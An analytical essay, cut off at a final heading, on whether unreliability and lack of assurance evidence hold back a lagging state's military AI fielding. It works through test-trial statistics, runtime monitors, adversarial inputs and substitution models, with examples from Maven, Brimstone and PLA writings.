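# Is Reliability What Holds Back a Lagging State's Military AI?

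## What would it mean for reliability to be the main thing holding back a military's AI?

Military artificial intelligence includes software that recognises targets in sensor images, steers drones, sorts intelligence reports and proposes plans to commanders. Armed forces adopt it at different speeds, and researchers disagree about why some fall behind. One explanation is that a lagging force can build prototypes that work on the test range, but its commanders don't trust them enough to use them because nobody can show how they will behave in a war. Rival explanations include a shortage of advanced chips, too little data, fragile communications and a rigid command structure. The answer matters to any state deciding whether to share its methods for making AI safe, for instance in the US-China dialogue on AI, because those methods might give a rival's forces exactly what they lack or might not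 help them at all.

A *lagging state* is one that is behind its rival, the *leading state*, in fielding a given kind of military AI. *Fielding* means giving a system to operational units for real use. Building a prototype or displaying one in a parade does not count.

### A program that worked until the angle changed

In 2021 Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, a senior intelligence officer in the US Air Force, described a test of an experimental target-recognition program, which Defense One reported in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program did well under ideal conditions, with a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at a slant. When the testers switched to a sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead, the program's accuracy fell to about 25 percent, while its own estimate of its accuracy was 90 percent.

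No sensible commander who had seen both results would let this program pick targets. But a commander could refuse such a program for several different reasons, and people who talk about "trustworthy AI" tend to conflate them.

*Raw performance* is how well a system does its task under the conditions its makers built it for. The program performed well on slanted views of one missile. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) defines accuracy in machine learning as how closely a model's outputs match the truth on test data. If the test images resemble the training images, a commander can learn little from high accuracy about how the model will perform on other kinds of images.

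*Reliability* is how consistently a system works as intended across the conditions it will meet, including unfamiliar and hostile ones. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) uses the word in a similarly broad way, to cover correct operation within acceptable limits, appropriate responses to inputs the system was not designed for, and security against attack. Maven, the Pentagon's targeting platform, illustrates how much conditions can matter. According to Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times in 2026, Maven identified objects with roughly 60 percent accuracy, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and its accuracy was under 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility.

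*Assurance* is evidence that justifies confidence in a system's reliability. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written largely from the Pentagon's AI office, defines it as "grounds for sufficient confidence" that a system will achieve its intended outcomes, within its defined scope, without unacceptable risks. A system can be reliable without such evidence. *Assurance knowledge* is the know-how for producing it, including how to test, monitor, bound and certify AI systems. Much of the evidence comes from *test and evaluation*, the trials and analysis a military uses to decide whether a system is fit to field.

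*Operator trust* is the willingness of commanders and crews to rely on a system, whether or not the evidence warrants it. The US Department of Defense uses "automation bias" for a tendency to consistently overestimate or underestimate how dependable automated systems are. In 2023 the Pentagon set up a centre to work out how to measure "calibrated trust", the level of trust a system warrants. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues) describes the effort to develop such measures for AI-enabled armaments.

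### Unreliable, unproven or distrusted

A system with good raw performance can still be held back because it is unreliable, because its reliability hasn't been proven, or because people distrust it even after its reliability has been proven. These problems need largely different remedies.

The Air Force program was simply unreliable. A less obvious example is Brimstone, a British anti-tank missile that entered service in 2005. According to CSIS, a Washington think tank, its radar seeker and recognition algorithms could search a designated area and pick out a vehicle to strike with no further human help. Its designers had Soviet tank columns in mind. Defense Media Network's *Dual Mode Brimstone Missile Proves Itself in Combat* explains that by the time the missile arrived, British forces were fighting irregulars who moved among civilians, and on radar a school bus looked much like a pickup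 truck full of insurgents. New rules of engagement required a person to watch each strike until impact, which ruled out the autonomous mode that set the missile apart.

The Royal Air Force got around this by adding a laser seeker, so that a person could guide the missile to a target. In Libya in September 2011, its Tornado jets found a large concentration of armoured vehicles and fired some two dozen missiles in a radar-guided salvo, with a separate target for each. CSIS records seven or eight vehicles destroyed and no reported collateral damage. So commanders accepted radar guidance against massed armour that they could not accept among civilian traffic. A system's reliability depends on where it is used, and more testing would not have made the original missile acceptable in the mixed traffic of Afghanistan, because it would only have confirmed the problem.

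A system that is reliable but unproven is harder to picture. In *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, a paper for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a US research centre, Tate (2021) compares it to early civil engineering, when it was often easier to build a bridge than to know how much weight it could bear. Tate thought developers were close to having systems whose use would be limited "not by their trustworthiness, but by our ability to understand" it. According to the US Department of Defense, this is difficult because outputs are hard to predict, small changes in input can matter a great deal, some models are opaque, and developers keep changing the configuration. Testers therefore struggle to generalise from their trials to conditions they have not tested.

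The UK Ministry of Defence forbids adopting a system when its "assurance risk", the risk that comes from the assurance process itself, is too great. Under this rule, a good system could go unused for lack of evidence that it is reliable. Examples would be very hard to find, because anyone who could show that an unused system was reliable would already have the missing evidence. I would therefore be somewhat suspicious of confident claims that a particular military is held back in this way.

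A proven but distrusted system fails when its users refuse to rely on it. In tests several years ago, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, put AI assistants into fighter cockpits, and at least one pilot switched the assistant off before it could help because he was convinced it would endanger him, according to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. The pilot may have been right, but a crew can also switch off a system that has passed every trial. Tate cites a medical parallel in which AI aids that helped doctors find cancers in controlled experiments raised costs without improving detection in ordinary practice. Design choices can make distrust worse. CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025), a study of Pentagon testing, warns that the novel tactics a machine-learning system discovers may improve its performance but inhibit its later adoption if developers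 neglect the concerns of testers and operators. Training, familiarity and a better interface might reassure a nervous pilot, but more test data at headquarters will not do much.

How much unreliability holds a system back also depends on the *acceptance threshold*, the level of demonstrated reliability a military requires before fielding it. The United States uses Maven widely despite the 2024 figures. The Ukrainian drone companies that spoke to Military Times build semi-autonomous targeting but leave the final decision to strike to a human operator. A force can thus field an imperfect system by accepting more risk or by giving the system less to do.

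### What it means for a constraint to bind

A *binding constraint* is the factor that currently limits the outcome, so easing it helps and easing the others does little. Suppose a navy wants AI-steered boats. Each year it can buy chips for 100 boats, provide secure radio links for 60, and produce enough test evidence to certify 20, so it fields 20. Doubling the chip supply would add no boats, while doubling the capacity to certify would bring the total to 40. Past 60 boats, radio links would become the binding constraint, and more testing capacity would not help. Real factors are less rigid (the British got around a weak seeker by paying for a laser), so a formal treatment would compare how much a small increase in each factor adds.

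What holds a military's AI back can also change quickly. In a US Air Force experiment in the summer of 2025, AI tools took about eight seconds to produce ten plans for matching weapons to targets, while human crews took 16 minutes to produce three. Some of the AI plans were not viable; The War Zone gives the example of an infrared-guided weapon assigned in cloudy weather. By January 2026, Breaking Defense (2026) had reported on a later experiment in which the best tools reached 97 percent viability and at least one made fewer errors than the humans. The experiments set different problems, so the figures do not show a trend. Still, a force whose planning software performs that well has less to gain from improving it on exercise problems, and more reason to ask whether it performs as well outside exercises.

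### The conditional and the premise

The argument that reliability holds back a lagging state contains two claims, and it is easy to slide from one to the other.

- *The conditional:* if reliability is the binding constraint, then assurance knowledge speeds the state's fielding more than better raw performance would.
- *The factual premise:* reliability is in fact the binding constraint.

Assurance knowledge might help a state a great deal if reliability were its main constraint, yet do little for it now because its real problem is chips. Reliability could also be the main constraint on a state that would gain almost nothing from assurance knowledge, either because its systems really do fail and better tests only document the failures, or because its crews distrust whatever the testers certify.

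People close to American testing offer some support for the conditional. Kapusta and colleagues attribute the slow adoption of many potential AI systems to uncertainty about development, testing, assurance and acquisition, among other things, and they expect clear assurance requirements to get products to users faster. This is a forecast about the leading state by the designers of a framework, and it applies much better to systems that are unproven than to systems that are unreliable.

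Simpson blamed the poor performance of the Air Force program's AI on the wrong training data. A skilled tester would have tried the overhead angle early and told the engineers what images to collect, and this is a real benefit of assurance knowledge. But according to the Defense One article, pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles from many angles are far harder to get than pictures of pedestrians. If nobody can get them or make convincing synthetic ones, the binding constraint is the lack of data, even though every officer involved would call the symptom unreliable AI.

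It is similarly unclear whether reliability is the main obstacle for China. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examined 59 Chinese-language journal articles from 2020 to 2022 by officers and researchers of the People's Liberation Army (PLA, China's armed forces), defence engineers and academics. Many of these experts feared that the PLA was behind the US military in developing and fielding AI, and many had misgivings about using insufficiently trustworthy systems in war. They also worried about data, high-end sensors, network security, wartime communications, and weak standards and testing. Sam Bresnick, a CSET researcher writing for CEPA, a policy institute, adds dependence on foreign chips, a possible shortage of skilled staff, and centralised decision-making that may limit the PLA's use of *decision-support systems*, software that sorts information or proposes options to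 a human commander. Reliability is clearly one of the obstacles, but listing them does not establish which one is holding the PLA back most.

### Behind in what?

The PLA aims for what it calls "intelligentized" warfare. The Pentagon's December 2025 report on China's military, quoted in California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China's Military*, describes this as the full integration of AI, big data and advanced computing into the joint force, which China regards as the next revolution in military affairs. Some versions include delegating battlefield decisions to AI with minimal human oversight, according to an article summarised on the page for CSET's *Machines in the Alleyways*. A force that delegates more decisions this way has fewer people left to catch a system's mistakes.

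Every military falls short of that ambition. China's position relative to the United States depends on the application, and Bresnick considers it impossible to know which country is ahead, and in which applications. According to DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China’s military notes Beijing’s progress on LLMs* (2025), the same Pentagon report found Beijing catching up in generative AI. That progress doesn't settle which military is ahead, because a state can have excellent language models and few of them in its command posts.

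Drone swarms, in which many drones coordinate their actions, are the most disputed case. The PLA decided in 2021 that it could aim to surpass the United States in swarms despite inferior drone technology overall, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Lessons learned with Chinese Characteristics* (2026). The Washington Times (2025) reported that the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research centre, judged in April 2025 that the PLA had not fully realised its swarm concepts, but that its thinking on them was probably more mature, and closer to use in a conflict, than its thinking on teaming drones with crewed weapons. Despite further public displays since then, the true extent of China's military AI remains unclear, according to experts cited in Euronews' *‘AI is the key to global power status’* (2026). If China turns out to be level with or ahead of the United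 States in swarms, unreliable AI can't explain a lag there, whatever is holding back China's target recognition or planning software.

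## How does assurance knowledge shorten the path from prototype to fielded system?

In the navy example, the prototype is an AI-steered boat that patrols a strait, avoids other vessels, and uses radar and cameras to tell warships from civilian ships. It works well off its home port, and the navy has to decide whether to send it out without a crew. Each encounter with another vessel is one trial, and the boat fails if it collides with the vessel or mistakes a civilian ship for a warship.

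Assurance knowledge can help at seven points between this prototype and the fleet. Some methods only show how reliable the boat already is, while others can make an unreliable boat usable by changing what it does or where it goes.

| Method | What it does for the boat | Problem it eases |
|---|---|---|
| Test design | Picks the encounters that teach testers most per trial | Unproven; also unreliable, if engineers can fix the faults it finds |
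| Validated simulation | Runs far more encounters than the navy could stage at sea | Unproven |
| Limits on operating conditions | Keep the boat in waters and weather it can handle | Unreliable and unproven |
| Detection of unfamiliar inputs | Warns that a ship or scene looks unlike the training data | Unreliable |
| Runtime monitoring | Takes control when the boat is about to do something unsafe | Unreliable and unproven |
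| Acceptance standards | Tell builders how much evidence is enough | Unproven |
| Operator training | Teaches crews when to rely on the boat | Distrusted |

### Choosing which encounters to test

Weather, sun angle, traffic, jamming and the behaviour of other vessels combine into far more encounters than any navy could stage. According to the US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), an autonomous system could easily face billions to trillions of combinations. The guidebook recommends starting with large batches of cheap simulated runs on single components, such as a camera and its recognition software. Testers then look for conditions where small changes sharply alter the output, and spend their expensive live trials there, because they learn very little from cases the system will obviously pass or fail.

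This is a good way to find faults, but it doesn't show how often the boat will fail on patrol. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) points out that finding an input that makes a program fail proves only that failure is possible. A boat that fails half of the hardest cases may still do very well in ordinary traffic. To estimate its failure rate, testers need a separate set of trials that samples the encounters the boat will have in service.

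Test design also affects which prototype a state picks. In *SULAND v2* (2026), a benchmark for software that spots landmines from drones and ground vehicles, the ranking of the detectors changed when the test images came from unfamiliar terrain. Larger versions of a detector did not consistently hold up better than smaller ones. A state that chose its detector by performance on familiar terrain could easily field the wrong one, and switching to a larger version would not reliably fix that.

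Simulation stretches the test budget only if it resembles the real world. Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues, who work mostly for the US Navy and Air Force, trained networks on simulated radar images of ten kinds of target and tested them on real ones (*Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, 2025). Networks trained on clean simulated images averaged between 11 and 26 percent accuracy. Adding heavy noise to the training images raised the range to between 73 and 92 percent, but the researchers needed real images to find the right amount of noise. The Department of Defense similarly tells testers to check simulated results against live ones and to fix the simulation when the two disagree.

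### How many clean trials are enough?

If the boat fails in a fraction p of encounters, and the trials are independent, it will get through n trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n. For 95 percent confidence, testers choose the n that brings this probability down to 5 percent:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

The navy needs 299 trials without a failure to show that the boat fails less than once in 100 encounters, and 2,995 to show that it fails less than once in 1,000. A boat that fails at the limit or more often would complete the series without a failure at most one time in 20.

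Allowing for even one failure raises the number of trials needed to meet the 1-in-100 target from 299 to 473. In *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for certifying AI control policies, the number of runs needed also grows rapidly as the observed failure rate approaches the allowed limit.

A boat that meets the standard can still fail these tests. If its true failure rate is 1 in 2,000, half what a 1-in-1,000 standard allows, it has only a 22 percent chance of getting through 2,995 trials without a failure. Even a boat that fails once in 10,000 encounters would fail the test about a quarter of the time. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), a paper on testing AI systems, therefore sets limits in advance on the chance of rejecting a good system and the chance of accepting a bad one.

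The choice of statistical method can affect the time to fielding as much as the boat itself does. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI under risk regulation, uses a very cautious formula, Hoeffding's inequality, and acknowledges that developers might abandon models that are in fact safe enough. For the boat, Hoeffding's inequality would require 14,979 clean trials to show a failure rate below 1 in 100, about fifty times as many as the exact formula for pass-or-fail trials. A navy whose statisticians know that the exact formula applies can skip the extra trials without changing the boat.

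Mathematical proof can replace some trials. CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon-sponsored information centre, recommends using it early in development to rule out whole classes of fault. Ray and Thakkar show that if a proof covers all but a fraction w of the inputs a program will receive, testers need only w times as many trials, provided they draw those trials from the inputs the proof doesn't cover. A proof that covered nine tenths of the boat's encounters would cut 2,995 trials to about 300. But Ray and Thakkar's tool handles deterministic programs that do whole-number arithmetic, so it might suit the boat's collision rules but not the neural network that processes its camera images.

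All these numbers are valid only if the trials are independent and resemble real service. Running 300 trials on one calm afternoon is closer to running a single long trial than to running 300 independent ones. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) also raises the possibility that a system passes every test because the test generator never produces the inputs that make the system fail.

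### What a monitor saves

Runtime monitoring can reduce the number of trials needed. The navy adds a simple, separately tested controller that watches the boat and takes over when the boat is about to break a safety rule. The controller might stop the boat, turn it away, or refer a doubtful identification to someone ashore. Engineers call this the Simplex architecture. According to *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating mission-critical engineering, it has spread to flight control and spacecraft.

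The Department of Defense accepts weaker evidence for certification when a system carries a validated monitor, because the monitor keeps some failures from causing harm. Suppose the navy knows that a boat's monitor catches 90 percent of failures in time to prevent harm. To keep uncaught failures below 1 in 1,000 encounters, the navy need only show that the boat itself fails less than once in 100, because the monitor misses a tenth of those failures. The navy then needs 299 trials instead of 2,995, which at ten encounters a day cuts testing from about ten months to one.

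The navy must also verify that the monitor catches 90 percent of failures. By the same formula, the monitor must catch 29 failures out of 29 for the navy to be 95 percent confident of that rate. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, a study of how carmakers could reduce road testing, explain that the permitted errors add up, so two results at 95 percent confidence guarantee only 90 percent for the combination. To keep 95 percent overall, the navy could split the permitted error evenly between the two results. It would then need 368 clean trials of the boat, and the monitor would have to catch 36 failures out of 36. The navy would still need far fewer trials than without the monitor, provided it has 36 failures to test the monitor on.

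Assurance knowledge probably doesn't shorten the path. A boat that fails once in 100 encounters needs about 3,600 ordinary trials to produce 36 failures, which is more than the 2,995 trials the monitor was supposed to replace. The navy has to get its failures with less effort, from simulation, from earlier and worse versions of the software, or from engineers who provoke them on purpose. Betschinske and colleagues discuss a similar problem with automatic emergency brakes. One proposed solution is to reuse recordings from older vehicles, but engineers must first show that the old data are equivalent for this purpose, and there is no settled way to do that. A lagging state's statisticians should know the trial-count formula, which is in textbooks, but a collection of realistic failures is much harder to get.

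The monitor also has to fail for different reasons than the boat. If both depend on the same camera, fog blinds both at once, and the 90 percent catch rate measured in clear weather no longer applies.

Flagging inputs that look unlike the training data is not a reliable substitute for searching for failures. Rainey and colleagues tested a detector that does this on four of their radar networks. On simulated images without the added noise, it flagged between 48 and 92 percent as unfamiliar, although the networks still classified them accurately. On real images it flagged only 16 to 32 percent, although the networks did worse on them. The researchers concluded that such a detector can't replace a measure of whether the classifier is right. Li, Lu and colleagues argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) that common detectors fail to distinguish an uncertain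 model from an unfamiliar input, and that bigger models and more data don't fix this. Such warnings may still be useful, but the navy can't include them in the calculation until it has measured how many actual failures they catch.

False alarms also cause problems. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) recommends pairing a learned model with a monitor, but notes that a monitor that warns about everything gives perfect safety and bad performance. If the boat's monitor referred half of all encounters to people ashore, every boat would need a dependable radio link and someone awake at the other end. For a navy already short of secure links, the main constraint would then be communications instead of certification.

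### An opponent who adapts

The monitor calculation treats the boat's failure rate as constant, whatever the navy does, but an enemy can change both that rate and the share of failures that the monitor catches.

Suppose the enemy finds a radar reflector that makes a fishing boat look like a frigate. The AI boat fails in 30 percent of encounters with the reflector, and the monitor catches only half of those failures, so 15 percent of these encounters end in an uncaught failure. That is 150 times the 1 in 1,000 rate the navy certified. If the enemy uses the reflector in one encounter in ten, the overall rate rises to about 16 in 1,000. Running 30,000 more trials without the reflector would not have revealed the problem. Ray and Thakkar make their guarantee conditional on a known pattern of inputs and leave adversarial behaviour to future work.

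Testers can and should look for such tricks themselves. Kapusta and colleagues describe how an organisation can miss them when a security team checks the software for familiar weaknesses, a safety board checks the machinery, and neither tries a doctored sensor input. But if testers search for a month and find none, they still can't work out a failure rate, because the enemy may be cleverer or have more time.

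Hard limits on what the boat may do should hold up better. If it can't fire without a person's approval, or can't leave a marked area, the reflector may still fool its recognition software, but the mistake will do less damage. The navy can also get faster at noticing new tricks, repairing the software and retesting it. In a long war, that speed may matter more than a very low failure rate at certification.

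### Narrower jobs, clearer standards and willing crews

Some of the most useful assurance knowledge is about how to field a system for a limited set of tasks. The Department of Defense recommends certifying autonomous systems task by task, much as a human trainee qualifies for simple duties before harder ones. The navy might first approve daylight patrols in home waters, where it has tested the boat well, and add night patrols later. Britain's radar-guided missiles in Libya show that a narrow job can be militarily valuable. But approval for daylight patrols in home waters would be of little use in a war fought at night in foreign waters.

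For some newer systems, testers may be able to support only narrow claims. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) reviewed 240 documented test practices. The agentic systems they consider pursue a goal through many steps, choose their own sources and tools, and keep a memory of earlier work. They found no support for broad claims about how such a system will behave in the field. They think testers can defend narrower claims if methods mature, for example that the system stays within a bounded mission or obeys a rule that software enforces. A lagging state that wants a general guarantee for an AI command assistant can't get the know-how from the leading state, which doesn't have it either. Test results also go out of date as the system's memory changes, so the state has to keep checking the system after fielding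 it.

Acceptance standards matter because someone must decide whether a system may fail once in 100 encounters or once in 1,000, and the stricter limit takes ten times as many trials to demonstrate. Without a standard, builders don't know when to stop testing, and an officer who approves an AI patrol boat has little defence if it hits a ferry. Some Chinese military writers complain that such standards are missing. The Department of Defense suggests using human performance as a benchmark. If crewed patrol boats fail in one encounter in 200, the navy could ask the AI boat to match that, which takes 598 trials without a failure. Insisting on 1 in 1,000 would delay a boat that already performs better than crewed ones.

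The navy still needs crews and commanders who will use the boat. In *Trust but Verify*, a study of language models for military decisions, US Air Force officer Perry (2026) argues that commanders should trust only measured, field-tested performance under pressure. Test evidence may not be enough when people can't judge the output for themselves. In the RAND report *Risk Assessment of Reinforcement Learning AI Systems*, Bunch, Hou and colleagues (2024) expect trust to become a problem once software that learns by trial and error takes on processes too large for people to evaluate.

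For physical systems like the boat, the Department of Defense recommends bringing operators into the simulations early, so they learn what data the system uses and can tell engineers what is wrong with it. This could lead operators to rely on the system less as well as more. A sailor who has watched the boat misread ships in fog will rightly overrule it in fog.

### When better testing delays fielding

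So far the boat has mostly been reliable enough to pass. Suppose instead that it fails in one encounter in 50, and that the navy, which knows little about testing, plans to accept it after 50 trials without a failure. The boat has a 36 percent chance of passing. If the navy learns to test properly and demands 299 trials without a failure, that chance drops to about 0.2 percent, so the new knowledge will almost certainly stop the navy from fielding the boat.

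The delay can last much longer than the test. Under a stopping rule that Betschinske and colleagues take from ISO 21448, an international safety standard for road vehicles, a single failure fails the whole series of trials. If the failure is severe enough, engineers must modify the system and start a new test. They can't add trials until the results look better, because that would let too many bad systems through. Once they have repaired the boat, its earlier clean trials apply to software that the navy no longer plans to use.

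Whether this counts as a delay depends on what the navy would have done otherwise. If the fault would have surfaced in the first month at sea and forced a recall, finding it in a trial saves time. If the navy would have kept the boat at sea and put up with the accidents, better testing gives it a more reliable boat, but later. The Department of Defense lists faster fielding among the benefits of its full test process and expects less rework later, but it gives no figure for the time saved and warns that the process takes considerable expertise, staff and equipment. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) likewise predicted that rigorous testing would significantly increase the US Air Force's ability to field AI. Neither supports its expectation by comparing programs that tested well with programs that tested badly.

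The length of the delay depends on the fault. Engineers might correct a bad steering rule in a week. If the boat misidentifies ships at night because nobody has enough night-time pictures of them, it will stay in port until somebody gets the pictures.

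## When is assurance knowledge worth more to a rival than better performance?

The value of assurance knowledge to a lagging state depends on what else the state lacks, such as night-time pictures of ships. A simple model with invented numbers shows how much that value can vary.

### The scarcest factor sets the total

Suppose a lagging state plans 100 missions for AI systems, and five factors each permit some of them. Its software performs well enough for 70 missions, and it has the evidence to approve systems for 30. It has enough data for 45, secure enough communications for 55, and a command structure that would let officers use AI in 60. Suppose also that the other factors permit every mission that the scarcest one permits. The number of missions the state can field, F, is then the smallest of the five figures:

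F = min(70, 30, 45, 55, 60) = 30

If a state's performance permits 70 missions, its data 45 and its assurance 30, it can field only 30. Raising the performance limit by 20 adds no missions, while raising the assurance limit by 20 adds 15, because the data permit only 45. If assurance instead permits 45 missions and data only 30, the state still fields 30, but raising the assurance limit by 20 adds none.

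An analyst who only counts fielded systems couldn't tell these two states apart, yet the same testing know-how would add 15 missions for one and none for the other. Even the state that gains would soon need more data too. To reach 55 missions, it needs 25 more points of assurance and 10 more of data.

The assurance figure also has a ceiling, because honest testing can justify only missions for which the systems are reliable enough. If they are reliable enough for 35 missions, perfect testing adds 5, and after that the engineers have to improve the systems. A bolder military could instead raise the assurance figure without any new knowledge by lowering its acceptance threshold.

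The model's assumption that the permitted missions overlap so neatly is optimistic. A state cannot field more missions than its scarcest factor permits, and may field far fewer. If each factor ruled out missions independently of the others, the state would field 70 percent of 30 percent of 45 percent and so on, or about 3 missions in 100. Another 20 points of performance would raise that to about 4, and another 20 points of assurance to about 5. Assurance still adds more, but performance now helps too.

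### When one factor can make up for another

Militaries also find ways around their shortages, as the British did with Brimstone's laser seeker. Human review can likewise make up for missing assurance. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that AI coding assistants spread widely despite imperfect reliability because a person reviews their output before it takes effect.

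Economists describe partial replacement of this kind with a constant-elasticity formula:

F = (Σ wᵢ xᵢ^r)^(1/r)

Here xᵢ is the figure for each factor, wᵢ is its weight (the weights add up to 1), and r sets how easily one factor replaces another. The formula has three useful special cases:

- At r = 1 it is a weighted average, and the factors are perfect substitutes.
- As r approaches 0 it becomes a weighted geometric mean.
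- As r falls towards minus infinity it becomes the minimum.

Economists usually quote the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − r), which runs from 0 for the minimum to infinity for perfect substitutes. The table below applies the formula to a performance score of 70 and an assurance score of 30. It weights the two equally and omits the other three factors.

| How well the two replace each other | σ | F at the start | Gain from 20 more performance | Gain from 20 more assurance |
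|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly | infinite | 50 | 10 | 10 |
| Well | 2.58 | 48 | 9 | 11 |
| Moderately (geometric mean) | 1 | 46 | 6 | 13 |
| Poorly | 0.61 | 43 | 4 | 15 |
| Not at all (minimum) | 0 | 30 | 0 | 20 |

So assurance is worth far more than performance only if performance is a poor substitute for it. With a geometric mean, assurance is worth about twice as much. Even then, raising performance to 100 would bring the total to only 55, while 20 more points of assurance would bring it to 59.

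The weights matter as well. For small improvements, the gain from a point of assurance divided by the gain from a point of performance is

(w_assurance / w_performance) × (70 / 30)^(1/σ)

If the right weights are 0.7 for performance and 0.3 for assurance, the first small improvement in either raises the geometric mean by the same amount. A 20-point gain in performance then adds about 10 points to the mean, and a 20-point gain in assurance adds about 9. A low assurance score is therefore not enough to show that assurance knowledge would help a rival more than better performance.

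The real value of σ is very hard to measure. The two in-between values in the table come from research on a different question, how far computing power and human researchers can replace each other in AI research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses 0.61. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, collected data on staff, wages and computing at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When they measured research computing directly, they estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which makes the two inputs good substitutes. When they instead counted how many experiments a company could run near the scale of its largest models, the estimate was indistinguishable from zero. They had 27 observations, some of them partly guesswork, but outsiders have much worse information about a foreign military's AI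 programs, so any precise value of σ for the PLA is a guess.

The returns to better AI may also be less smooth than the formula implies. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and Immorlica, 2026) models work as a series of interdependent steps, where a firm can hand a run of neighbouring steps to AI. In this model, returns don't rise or fall steadily as AI quality improves. A military might similarly gain little from several improvements in target recognition, and then a great deal from the one that lets it stop checking every intermediate step.

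The table treats each 20-point improvement as free, which suits the question of sharing knowledge, but a state that pays for its own improvements has to choose among them. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models an AI race in which competitors split their spending between safety, which determines the chance of a disaster, and performance, which determines how well they compete. Spending more on safety therefore leaves less for competing. In the minimum model, by contrast, the lagging state competes better by moving money from performance to assurance. If a point cost the same for every factor and the state could move points freely, it would do best to set all five factors at 52.

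### Can better performance cure unreliability?

These calculations all treat performance and assurance as separate quantities. A sceptic could object that a capable enough system makes few mistakes anywhere, so better performance removes the reliability problem by itself.

The arithmetic of long tasks supports the sceptic. If a system gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the task, it completes t steps with probability p^t. A planning assistant that is right 95 percent of the time at each step finishes a 20-step task 36 percent of the time. At 99 percent, it finishes 82 percent of the time. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same relationship to calculate the longest task a system can finish with probability s, which is about ln(s) / ln(p) steps. For an even chance of success, that limit rises from about 14 steps at 95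 percent to 69 at 99 percent. An improvement that looks small on a test of single steps can therefore make a system useful for much longer tasks.

The formula assumes that every step is equally hard, that errors are independent and that the system never corrects itself. Sinha and colleagues tested what happens in practice with a repetitive task. They gave language models a list of words, each paired with a number, and asked them to look up certain words and keep a running total of their numbers. Most models almost always got the first step right, but even the best performer in this experiment fell below 50 percent success within 15 steps, partly because models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. Making the models larger didn't remove this effect, but models that reasoned before answering didn't suffer from it. One of these, OpenAI's GPT-5, completed more than 2,100 steps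 in a single turn. In this case, a more capable kind of model removed a form of unreliability, and the testers' only contribution was finding the problem.

Rabanser and colleagues found much less improvement. They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, as agents that answered research questions and handled simulated airline customers. The researchers ran each task five times, reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made some of the agents' tools fail. Accuracy rose a lot over the two years, but overall reliability rose only a little, and barely at all on the research questions. Some parts of reliability improved noticeably, such as how well the models' stated confidence matched their results. Consistency from one run to the next remained low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

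This doesn't refute the sceptic, because Rabanser and colleagues designed their measures to be independent of accuracy. A system whose accuracy rises from 60 to 90 percent fails a quarter as often, and most commanders would call that more reliable, even if its remaining failures are just as erratic. The researchers accept that a perfectly accurate model would also be reliable, but reply that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks. They also point out that one model may always fail on the same tasks, so its users can avoid giving it those tasks, while an equally accurate model fails on different tasks each time.

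The better reply to the sceptic is that a reliable system still has to pass the acceptance threshold. Suppose a military will field the 20-step assistant only if testers can show, with 95 percent confidence, that it succeeds at least 80 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step, its true success rate is 82 percent, which meets the standard so narrowly that testers would need about 3,000 runs to have a four-in-five chance of proving it. Better performance helps here too, because at 99.9 percent per step the assistant finishes 98 percent of its tasks and about 20 runs would be enough.

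Better performance can't shorten every test in this way, though. Even a boat that never fails needs the full 2,995 clean trials to meet the 1-in-1,000 standard, unless the navy has a proof or a monitor that reduces that number. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes a similar difficulty. It estimates the length of task (measured by the time a human expert would need) that AI agents can complete with 50 or 80 percent success. The trends at those two levels are very similar, and METR expects the trend at higher levels of reliability to resemble them. But it doesn't report a figure for 99 percent success, which would take many more tasks to measure accurately. Reliability at those higher levels may well be improving along with capability, but nobody can yet demonstrate it.

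The disagreement with the sceptic is about how much better performance also raises assurance. In the minimum model, a 20-point gain in performance would have to raise assurance by 15 points to be worth as much as a 20-point gain in assurance. With the geometric mean in the table, it would have to raise assurance by about 9. When the conditions of use match those of the test, as in the running total, better performance probably adds a lot of assurance. But the Air Force program failed when the camera angle changed, which suggests that high accuracy on familiar images may add very little. Performance is an even less dependable source of assurance when an enemy chooses the conditions, and Rabanser and colleagues left deliberate attacks out of their tests.

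### How economists look for a binding constraint

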